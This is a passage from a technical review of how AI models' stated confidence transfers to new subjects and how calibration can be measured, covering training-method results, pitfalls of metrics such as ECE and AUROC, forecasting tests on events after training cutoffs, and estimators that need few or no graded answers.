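| CalibSFT alone, mathematics | Eight other sets | 0.142 | 0.469 → 0.255 | 0.657 → 0.612 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, mixture | Medicine | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, mixture | Law | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, mixture | Misconceptions | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |

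Comparisons down a column need caution, because the models, tests and prompts all differ.

"Transfer" can mean that training improves confidence on the new subject, or that confidence becomes as good there as on the training subject. Most rows show improvement on both measures, but few come close to matching the training subject, which a user would need in order to take a stated 90% at face value.

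### Where calibration transfers

The best case in the table is CALIBER's larger model on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate science questions. Its ECE was 0.025 there and 0.022 on mathematics, even though its accuracy fell from 82% on mathematics to 58% on GPQA. The result is probably somewhat lucky, since with so few questions chance could move measured accuracy by up to about 7 points. On TriviaQA, the same model's confidence was off by 11 points, but it separated right answers from wrong ones even better than on mathematics.

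The smaller model was also well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.093 on GPQA and 0.082 on TriviaQA. But its AUROC on GPQA was only 0.585, so its confidence there was about right on average but of little use for deciding which answers to trust.

Calibration on the training subject didn't predict which method would transfer. Finlay and colleagues also trained a version with the two targets swapped, so that the confidence given before reasoning had to match the correctness of one particular answer and the confidence given after it had to match the overall success rate. For the smaller model, the swapped version was slightly better calibrated than the original on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028, but much worse on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.529 against 0.296.

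Transfer to medicine and law was partial. Steyvers and colleagues reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on both, but it remained at 0.18 on medicine and 0.20 on law. When they also trained the model to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, ECE fell to 0.15 on both subjects, and AUROC rose to 0.79 on medicine and 0.66 on law. Practice at judging its own answers in more than one way seems to have taught the model a more general skill.

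Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR transfers better when the model reasons about its uncertainty in writing. When they removed this reasoning, ECE on other subjects rose from 0.21 to 0.26. When they asked the correctness-trained model to reason this way, its ECE fell only from 0.46 to 0.39, so the reward mattered more than the instruction to reflect.

### Where only discrimination transfers

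Fan and colleagues' experiment best isolates the effect of the training subject, because they trained RLCR on either code or mathematics and then used the same code test for both.

| Training | Accuracy on code | ECE on code | AUROC on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| Mathematics | 50.2% | 0.228 | 0.792 |

The model trained on mathematics separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well, but its calibration error was three times as large. A user could still send the model's least confident answers to a human for checking, but couldn't rely on the confidence values themselves.

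In the other direction, calibration differed little. On mathematics, RLCR had an ECE of 0.170 after training on code and 0.159 after training on mathematics. This is weak evidence of good transfer because even training on mathematics didn't produce good calibration. Several of the tests were mathematics contests, which may have been harder than the training problems.

RLCR trained on HotpotQA also had nearly the same AUROC on the six other datasets (0.68) as on HotpotQA (0.69), but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error outside the training domain is often still high in absolute terms.

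SimpleQA is the extreme case. CALIBER's larger model answered only 5% of the questions correctly, yet its average confidence must have been roughly 45%. That was still much lower than after correctness training, when the ECE was 0.942, and the model tended to be more confident on the few answers it got right.

On questions about common misconceptions, Steyvers and colleagues' training improved the model's discrimination between correct and incorrect answers, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.10 to 0.18. They don't mark the increase as statistically significant. The model may have learned to lower its confidence by more than this test required, because before training it was overconfident on its training subjects, with calibration errors of 41 to 75 points.

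### Where neither transfers

The ICML 2026 paper *Confidence is Not Universal* reports the clearest failures of transfer. It divides tasks into those that mainly require reasoning and those that mainly require finding or copying information. Training a model to state its confidence on one kind of task carried over to other tasks of that kind, but it made both calibration and accuracy worse on the other kind.

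The paper's explanation is that confidence means something different in each family. Suppose a model must find last year's sales in a long report and calculate the growth rate. It could be unsure whether it found the right figure or whether it did the arithmetic correctly. Signs of an arithmetic mistake don't help much in judging whether the figure came from the wrong table, so a model trained on one kind of doubt may misjudge the other. The paper proposes training separate confidence estimates for reasoning and for locating evidence, and reports that this restored transfer between the families with supervised fine-tuning alone.

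Other studies fit this division only partly. CALIBER and RLCR both improved calibration on trivia-type questions after training on mathematics, where the two-family account predicts harm. Both used reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference. HotpotQA requires a model to both find and combine evidence, so training on it could teach both kinds of doubt.

CalibSFT's result fits the division better. Wang and colleagues trained it on mathematics and tested it mostly on questions that depend on facts or on a given text. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by nearly half, from 0.469 to 0.255, which on its own would look like successful transfer. But AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. The model had become less confident overall, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

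Adding RLCR after CalibSFT reversed the loss of discrimination, raising AUROC on the same eight sets to 0.713, and lowered ECE to 0.182. Both results were better than RLCR achieved alone. Wang and colleagues found similar gains when they added CalibSFT to four other reinforcement-learning methods, so the loss seems to come from stopping after the supervised stage.

One method that Finlay and colleagues compared with CALIBER shows that a good calibration score can completely fail to transfer. In this method, the model states its confidence only before reasoning. On mathematics, the larger model trained this way had an ECE of 0.023, almost as good as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508. The table also includes an estimate of the model's average confidence on each test, calculated from its accuracy and ECE by assuming that it was either consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident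 on that test.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.8% | 0.023 | 80.5% |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 0.190 | 80.4% |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.183 | 80.4% |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.756 | 80.5% |

The model apparently gave a confidence of about 80% whatever the question. It looked calibrated on mathematics because its accuracy there was also close to 80%, but the same confidence would be too high on subjects where it was right less often.

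Skills can also fail to transfer when the subject stays the same but the form of the question changes. Steyvers and colleagues found that training a model to put a number on its confidence didn't reliably help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training on the comparison didn't reliably improve its numerical estimates. The model learned the two tasks largely as separate skills, even though both seem to require the same self-knowledge.

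### Nearly every test had an answer key

The new subjects in these experiments differ greatly from the training subjects, but almost all are checkable. The science, medical and legal questions were mostly multiple choice, the trivia questions had accepted short answers, and programs tested the code. Researchers needed checkable answers to measure calibration. The results therefore show how confidence transfers to new checkable tasks, but are only indirect evidence about tasks that nobody can check.

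A model trained on test questions may learn signs of difficulty, such as conflicting evidence or a long chain of uncertain steps, that are just as useful for judging a research strategy. But test writers usually select questions on which experts agree, so a model could also learn that a fluent, standard argument tends to lead to the accepted answer. Such an argument might be a poor guide to whether a ten-year research strategy will succeed.

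The medical test that Steyvers and colleagues used comes closest to the unanswerable cases. Some of its questions describe fictional conditions, and the correct response is "I don't know." Even on these questions, the model's answers could be graded only because the test writers knew which conditions they had invented.

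## Measuring calibration on new distributions when answers can be checked

With an answer key like the one for that medical test, researchers can measure calibration on new questions directly. But first they have to choose how the new questions will differ from the old ones.

A standard test set can't show whether a model is calibrated on new distributions, because it comes from the same distribution as the training data. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) found in *The Calibration Generalization Gap* that neural networks are usually calibrated on their training examples, and that calibration error increases from the training set to a standard test set by no more than the error rate does. A model that is about as accurate on the test set as on its training data will therefore usually look calibrated on both, even if it is poorly calibrated on other distributions.

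### Four ways to create a shift

| Design | Example | What changes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded corruption | Blur photographs at five strengths | The inputs (covariate shift) | New subjects and new base rates |
| Held-out subject or language | Train on mathematics, test on trivia | The inputs, and usually the share of right answers | Which difference caused the result |
| Later period | Ask about events after training ended | Possibly inputs, base rates and right answers together | Outcomes that take years |
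| Harder questions | Move from school problems to research problems | The inputs and the share of right answers | Changes of subject |

Corrupting the inputs gives researchers the most control over the shift. A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so they can increase the blur step by step without changing the right answers. But few real shifts consist of blur alone.

Testing on a held-out subject is more realistic, but the results are harder to interpret. When Finlay and colleagues moved their larger model from mathematics to SimpleQA, the subject, the difficulty and the kind of knowledge all changed at once. Translating the same questions into another language keeps the content fixed, but a poor translation can make a question harder.

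In a later period, people can ask about new things, some outcomes can become more common, and old answers can go out of date, all at once. Researchers can't control the mix of these changes, and they have to wait for the outcomes, so they tend to choose questions that resolve within weeks or months. Harder questions work best as a test when researchers set the difficulty before seeing any answers, as LifeEval did with its margins.

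### Calibration under increasing corruption

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how well different methods stay calibrated as the inputs change.

| Data | Task | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | Rotate the images or slide them sideways |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Classify photographs | Apply 16 distortions, each at 5 strengths |
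| 20 Newsgroups | Sort messages by topic | Use messages on ten topics the model never learned |
| Criteo | Predict clicks on advertisements | Replace some of the data with random values |

They compared an ordinary network with several methods meant to give better probabilities. For temperature scaling, they fitted the temperature on unaltered data. Ensembles averaged the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points. Dropout switched off random parts of one network and averaged its predictions over many runs. Stochastic variational inference learned a range of plausible values for each network parameter instead of a single value.

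Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the shift increased. Temperature scaling had a low ECE on unaltered and slightly altered photographs. Its ECE rose considerably with stronger distortion, though it was still better than no correction. On the advertising data, however, its Brier score was worse than the uncorrected network's.

Ensembles held up best on most of the datasets. Averaging the networks' predictions lowers confidence when they disagree. If one network is 95% sure that a blurred photograph shows a cat and another is 90% sure that it shows a dog, their average confidence in "cat" is 52.5%. On a clear photograph they would usually agree, and averaging would change little. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Making a single network larger didn't help in the same way, so the advantage didn't come simply from having more parameters.

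MNIST was the exception. Stochastic variational inference was the least accurate method on unaltered digits but did best by far under strong shift. A researcher who had tested only on MNIST would therefore have recommended a method that was hard to get working on larger datasets.

### Newer image models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) studied 180 image models from 16 families. Calibration got worse as distribution shift increased, but more slowly in some of the newest families, such as vision transformers. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary photographs but better calibrated on shifted ones.

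Ovadia and colleagues found that better calibration on familiar data usually didn't mean better calibration on shifted data. Minderer and colleagues later found that the model designs that were best calibrated on ordinary photographs were also best calibrated on a range of shifted ones. Both findings can be true because the earlier study compared ways of improving one network, while the later one compared different networks.

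*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three recent image models and three older ones on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. The recent models were underconfident on ordinary photographs, and their expected calibration error (ECE) fell as the distortion increased. On a newly collected set of similar photographs, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

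A falling ECE doesn't show that a model responds well to the shift. In this example, blur has no effect on either model's confidence.

| Model | Photographs | Confidence | Share right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Clear | 90% | 85% | 0.05 |
| Older | Blurred | 90% | 70% | 0.20 |
| Recent | Clear | 80% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Recent | Blurred | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The older model's ECE quadruples and the recent model's falls to zero, only because accuracy changed. The example also shows how recalibration can make calibration worse. A correction fitted to clear photographs would raise the recent model's confidence to 90%, which is 10 points too high on the blurred ones. Hekler and colleagues saw this with a model called EVA, whose ECE at the two strongest levels of distortion was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

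Calibration findings on everyday photographs may not apply to other images. On four sets of medical images, including X-rays and ultrasound scans, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the models were old or new. Minderer and colleagues had found the reverse on ImageNet.

### How a calibration score can mislead

ECE depends on how many answers are in each group, as well as on where the groups begin and end. A perfectly calibrated model won't be right on exactly eight of every ten answers it gives 80% confidence, and ECE counts every chance deviation as an error. The table shows the average ECE for such a model if its confidence is always near 80% and the evaluator uses ten equal groups.

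| Questions | Answers per group | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

If a model were perfectly calibrated on both 10,000 familiar questions and 100 new ones, its measured ECE would still be ten times higher on the new ones. Minderer and colleagues sorted answers into 100 groups and Hekler and colleagues used 15, so their ECE figures aren't strictly comparable either.

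A forecaster that gives every answer the same confidence and has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero can keep that score on a new subject if the new questions are about as hard as the old ones.

Combining subjects can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose a model answers 100 law questions and 100 chemistry questions, always with 70% confidence.

| Subject | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
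|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 50% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| Chemistry | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |

AUROC can mislead in a similar way. If the model gave 50% to every law question and 90% to every chemistry question, its confidence still couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either subject. But its AUROC over both subjects would be 0.74, because it would be more confident in the subject where it was more often right.

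Evaluators should therefore report all five measures for each domain, along with the number of questions and the grouping method. Mean confidence and accuracy show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident overall, which ECE does not. Both ECE and AUROC are needed because calibration and discrimination don't always transfer together. Igoe and colleagues trained models to judge scientific evidence and found that calibration carried over to new domains but discrimination didn't. After RLCR training on mathematics, discrimination carried over to code better than calibration did.

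### Why events after training make a clean test

A model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that happened after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The outcome also provides the correct answer, so nobody has to write an answer key.

Testing a model on outcomes from after its training cutoff works only if the outcomes did occur after that date. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models whether large cancer trials would run to completion. Results typically appear in the public registry a year after a trial ends, so selecting trials by the date their results appeared can include some that ended before the cutoff. All the trials in Fezzi's main test had finished collecting their main data before Claude Opus 5.5's cutoff. Even when Fezzi removed each trial's name and number, the model could give the exact eight-digit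 registration number for 69% of them.

A question can also contain clues to its answer. The registry replaces a trial's planned number of patients with the number who joined. The median was 96 for trials that stopped early and 296 for those that finished, so anyone who saw this number had a strong clue to whether the trial had finished.

With the number removed, GPT-5.5's forecasts separated completed trials from stopped ones with an AUROC of 0.844 on the main test and 0.647 on 136 trials whose outcomes became final after its cutoff. The later trials may also have been harder to predict, so the model's inability to recall their outcomes might not explain the whole drop.

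*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models with the forecasting community Metaculus. On 568 forecasting questions, the models had Brier scores between 0.161 and 0.183, and on a "clean" subset of 414 questions their scores worsened to between 0.212 and 0.248. Metaculus's score worsened much less, from 0.084 to 0.100, so the clean questions seem to have been only slightly harder for people.

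### The 2025 prediction-market test

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on future events. All the questions resolved in October or November 2025, after every model's cutoff. Each model answered "yes" or "no" and was supposed to give the probability that the answer was "yes". The numbers of "no" answers below are estimated from Nel's other published scores.

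| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence in own answer | Reported ECE | "No" answers | Probabilities below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.120 | About 190 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.284 | About 200 | 42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.298 | About 210 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.297 | About 225 | 117 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.395 | About 230 | 1 |

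Nel concludes that extended reasoning made calibration worse, because GPT-5.2 had the highest ECE. The last two columns suggest instead that GPT-5.2 was stating confidence in its own answer, so the ECE calculation treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". A model that answers "no" should give "yes" a probability below 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always did, but GPT-5.2 answered "no" about 230 times and gave a number below 50% only once. The other three models seem to have sometimes stated confidence in their own answers too.

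Comparing accuracy with mean confidence in the model's own answer largely avoids the problem. By that measure, all five models were still overconfident by 4.5 to 16 points. When GPT-5.2 was more than 90% confident, it was wrong about 28% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, the only one better than the 0.24 a forecaster would get by using the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the probability for every question, though the mix-up probably worsened the other models' scores. Its ECE was much worse than that forecaster's. In Nel's full collection of 1,531 questions, 42% resolved "yes", and someone who gave 42% to each of the 300 test questions would have had an ECE of about 0.02 without knowing anything about the events.

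Questions that resolve within two months also cover only a narrow range of future events. They can test how a model handles outcomes it hasn't seen, but a ten-year strategy differs from them in many ways besides its time horizon.

### Chatbots and people judging their own performance

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether people and chatbots learn from doing a task. Bittel describes the study in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. The tasks covered trivia, American football games, the Academy Awards and a game of identifying hand-drawn sketches, and participants estimated their scores before and after each one.

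People and chatbots were both overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, people typically lowered their estimates. Trent Cash, who led the study, gives the example of someone who expects 18 right answers, gets 15, and then estimates 16. The chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident. Google's Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated it had identified more than 14.

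The study compared estimated total scores with actual scores, so it can't show whether the chatbots were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. The researchers collected the data over two years from models that are now old. Sketches are also an unusual test because the right answer is whatever the artist meant to draw, so a sensible guess can be wrong.

### Tests of more recent models

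In 2026, several groups repeated these designs with newer models. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. On questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for a constant forecast. Three of the models had cutoffs after that date, so they may have remembered some of the answers. But the fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, had the best score, so memory probably doesn't explain the models' advantage. Its Brier score was 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, a far larger difference than any between the four models' overall scores, although only 34 questions were about geopolitics.

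Calibration can depend as much on the form of a question as on its subject. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned published scientific advances into several kinds of question. When models had to choose which of four methods would lead to an advance, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.033 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECE of 0.022. When they had to say whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, all six models had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.31, and their accuracy was close to chance. The answer key for the second test may be less reliable, because its false claims were altered versions of real findings, and another laboratory might have shown one of them to be true.

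Overconfidence in forecasting can be avoided. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a small open model trained on about 2,100 forecasting questions had a lower calibration error than any of the larger commercial models in the comparison.

The largest errors come from a test with much harder questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model gave a probability for each, then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures that someone had already solved or that had no clear true-or-false answer.

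The model's average forecast for the other 87 conjectures was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. The forecasts were still useful for choosing problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70.

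Letting the model choose the problems probably made its overconfidence look worse than it would be on conjectures in general. If a model's forecasts contain random errors, choosing the highest ones selects many that are too high, whereas a calibrated forecaster could discard every forecast below 50% and still be calibrated on the rest. A stronger model that made the same forecasts but solved half of the conjectures could lower its ECE to roughly 0.12, even if it were no better at predicting which ones it could solve.

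### When people disagree about the answer

All these scores depend on the answer key being right. Suppose 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 60 say yes. A standard key records only "yes", so a model that always agrees with the majority is marked correct every time, and recalibration pushes its confidence towards 100%.

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured the effect of fitting temperatures to majority labels, using photographs each labelled by about 51 people and sentence pairs each judged by 100. For every model, Dogah fitted one temperature to the majority labels and another to the full spread of judgements. When scored against that spread, the majority-label temperature gave a worse Brier score than the other in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for sentence pairs.

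The models were small, and Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different examples. The sentence pairs came from a collection chosen for its ambiguity, so part of the larger difference may come from a shift to more ambiguous questions rather than from the choice of labels.

Whether a model's confidence should match the spread of people's answers also depends on what that confidence refers to. If 60% of viewers say that a blurred photograph shows a ship, a confidence of 60% is right when it means the chance that a randomly chosen viewer would say yes. But when it means the chance that the photograph does show a ship, the viewers' answers are only evidence about what is in it.

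### When the key is wrong

Some answer keys contain mistakes, and models are now good enough to expose them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but in each case the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answer was correct. Two questions also left conventions unspecified, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

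*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports similar faults in six widely used physics tests. In three of the tests, physicists reviewed 152 answers marked wrong and attributed only four to errors by the model. The rest were marked wrong because of faulty questions, answer keys or grading programs. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review, partly because the physicists removed 86 of the 202 questions.

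These results concern accuracy, but the same faults would distort measurements of calibration. A model with an average confidence of 80% on those physics questions would have looked 33 points overconfident before the review and 1 point overconfident after it.

Wrong answer keys distort measured calibration most for strong models. Suppose 10% of a test's keys are wrong and never match the model's answers. A model that is right 60% of the time will have 46 of every 100 answers marked wrong, about 6 of which are actually right. A model that is right 99% of the time will have about 11 marked wrong, about 10 of which are actually right. The second model will look about 10 points overconfident even if it is perfectly calibrated. If harder questions have less reliable keys, some of the overconfidence measured on them will come from wrong keys.

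For four of the six tests, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. This saves experts' time, but it misses questions where the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, and those questions raise its measured accuracy. To find them, reviewers would also have to check a sample of the answers marked right.

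## Estimating calibration when few or no answers can be checked

When no answer key exists, experts may be able to grade a sample of the answers. Other methods need fewer graded answers from the target distribution, or none, but each relies on an assumption instead.

| Method | Graded answers needed from the target | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Tens to thousands | The sample is random and the grading is right |
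| Conformal prediction | Nine or more for a 90% guarantee, or none with reweighting | Graded and new questions are interchangeable, or differ in a known way |
| AI judge corrected by experts | Few or none | The judge makes the same errors on ungraded answers as on graded ones |
| Importance weighting | None | Every kind of target question has been graded somewhere, and the right answers haven't changed |
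| Average thresholded confidence | None | A confidence threshold from familiar questions still gives the right accuracy |
| Agreement between answers | None | Answers that agree tend to be right |
| Consistency checks | None, from the target or anywhere else | Contradictions are a sign of wider error |

### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to thousands of legal answers, but only 80% are right. A lawyer who checks a random sample will need about

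n = [(1.96 √(c(1 − c)) + 0.84 √(a(1 − a))) / (c − a)]²

answers to discover this, where c is the claimed share of right answers and a is the true share. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the error. Here n = [(0.588 + 0.336) / 0.1]², or about 85. If the true share were 85%, the lawyer would need about 315.

| Claimed | True | Answers to check | Mistakes expected if the claim is right | Mistakes expected at the true rate |
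|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 85 | 9 | 17 |
| 99% | 98% | 980 | 10 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 9,900 | 10 | 20 |

In every row, the model makes twice as many mistakes as its confidence implies. The lawyer needs to see about the same number of mistakes in each row, but mistakes become ten times rarer from one row to the next, so she has to check the most answers where the model is most confident. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that all answers in a row have the same confidence.

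An AI judge can make a small number of expert grades go further. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and it accepts 72% of the new answers, then their accuracy a satisfies

0.9a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.72, so a = 0.7

In simulations, this correction stayed unbiased when the graded answers were much more or less accurate than the new ones. But it assumes that the judge's two error rates stay the same. If the new subject is harder and the judge accepts 60% of wrong answers there, the same 72% means only 40% of the answers are right.

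### Importance weighting

If nobody has graded answers from the target, a developer can reweight graded answers from elsewhere so that their mix of questions matches it. Each graded question xᵢ gets a weight equal to how much more common such questions are in the target:

wᵢ = p_target(xᵢ) / p_graded(xᵢ)

estimated accuracy = Σ wᵢ × correctᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Applying the same weights within each confidence group estimates calibration error. Suppose 900 of 1,000 graded questions are type A, which the model gets right 95% of the time, and 100 are type B, which it gets right 45% of the time. If the target is 10% type A and 90% type B, type A questions get a weight of 1/9 and type B questions a weight of 9. The estimated accuracy is then 50%, which matches the true accuracy on the target.

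The estimate depends mostly on the 100 type B answers, so it is less precise than 1,000 answers would suggest. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

This comes to about 123 in the example. If only 10 of the 1,000 graded questions resemble the target at all, the others have weights near zero and the effective sample size is about 10. At an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error would then be about 25 points.

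If nobody has graded a kind of question that appears in the target, that kind would need an infinite weight, and there is no graded answer to apply it to. The formula still produces a number, but it describes only the rest of the target. If 40% of the target questions are of an ungraded kind and the model is right on 80% of the others, the formula gives 80%, but the true accuracy could be anywhere from 48% to 88%.

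Questions can also differ in ways that the weights don't capture. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that some differences are outside the text, such as who wrote it. Others are in the text but disappear when a model turns it into a list of numbers. Ignoring these differences can make the estimated performance too optimistic. They prove that the resulting bias is at most

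ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Here ρ, C_Y and C_D describe how strongly the hidden differences affect the results and the weights, and σ measures how poorly the visible features predict the model's errors. The last term, ν, is the square root of the average squared weight when the weights average 1, so ν² is roughly the number of graded answers divided by the effective sample size. With an effective sample of 10 out of 1,000, ν is about 10, so the limit on the bias is ten times as high as with equal weights, if the other terms are the same. Developers can estimate σ and ν from their data but must make informed guesses about the other three.

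### Average thresholded confidence

The simplest estimate that needs no weights is the model's average confidence on the new questions. But this assumes that the model is calibrated there, which is the point in doubt. For average thresholded confidence (ATC), Garg and colleagues use only the order of the confidences:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on familiar questions with known answers.
2. Score each answer by its confidence, or by the negative entropy of the model's probabilities.
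3. Find the threshold at which the share of familiar answers above it equals the accuracy.
4. Count the share of new answers above the same threshold. This is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a model is right on 80% of familiar questions and its confidence takes three values.

| Confidence | Share of familiar answers | Share of new answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 35% | 20% | 50% |
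| Average confidence | 80% | 62% |

The threshold is between 35% and 80%, because 80% of the familiar answers are above that point. Only 50% of the new answers are above it, so

estimated calibration gap = estimated accuracy − average confidence = 50% − 62% = −12 points

This suggests that the model is 12 points overconfident on the new questions. But if it were still calibrated at each of the three confidence levels, its accuracy would be 62% and the gap would be zero. ATC assumes that accuracy falls faster than confidence in a particular way.

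The assumption worked in many of Garg and colleagues' tests. The table gives the average error of each estimate of accuracy, in percentage points. All the models had temperature scaling fitted on familiar data, and ATC used negative entropy. The disagreement method estimates a model's error rate by how often it disagrees with a second model trained the same way from a different random start.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
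|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet photographs, distorted | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Handwritten digits from other collections | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| New subtypes of known living things | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| New subtypes of known objects | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row, but it was still off by 11 to 18 points in the last two rows, which are the closest to a new subject. An error that large could easily hide a serious calibration gap or create a false one.

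Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in a single average gap between confidence and accuracy, so *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) divides the new answers into groups by confidence. For each group, it rescales the accuracy measured on familiar data to fit the estimated overall accuracy on the new data, then compares the result with the group's average confidence. This estimates ECE without checking any of the new answers, but it assumes that accuracy falls in a similar way in every group.

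### Newer estimators and how they fail

Later comparisons are less favourable to ATC. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested nine existing estimators on 18 shifts in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*. The average error was 8.5 points for ATC and 12.3 for average confidence. On handwritten digits the ranking reversed: the error was 2.0 for average confidence and 10 to 14 for two versions of ATC. They used a different network and tested it at several stages of training, so a method's success on one network may be weak evidence that it will work on another.

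The paper's own method adds a second prediction from CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions. It had the lowest average error, 6.5 points, and did very well on ordinary small photographs. Its error on handwritten digits was 12 points, so the method needs an outside model that has learned something about the new subject.

Another sign of trouble is that a model gives nearly every input the same few labels. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 measures of how confident predictions are and how widely they spread across the classes. On distorted ImageNet photographs, ATC tracked accuracy almost perfectly for two networks (R² of 0.98) but poorly for a third, ConvNeXt (R² of 0.41). The nuclear norm, which combines confidence and spread, had an R² of 0.97 for ConvNeXt. It became less reliable when some classes were much more common than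 others, because a good model should then give uneven predictions. A high R² shows only that a measure rises and falls with accuracy. Converting the measure into an accuracy percentage requires test sets with known answers.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) shows how badly a threshold can transfer. Its detector uses a video model's internal state to predict whether the model has seen enough evidence to answer a question. The detector's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside test. On that test, it was right 14% of the time with the old threshold, versus 87% with a threshold chosen using the test's answers. Corrections without labels couldn't fix this. One method for label shift starts from the share of cases above the faulty threshold, and temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy at a fixed threshold.

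### Agreement between answers

Developers can ask a language model the same question many times and see how often its answers agree. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* trains a calibrator on this agreement, so it doesn't need to know the correct answers. Agreement tracked accuracy on average across 36 combinations of model and dataset.

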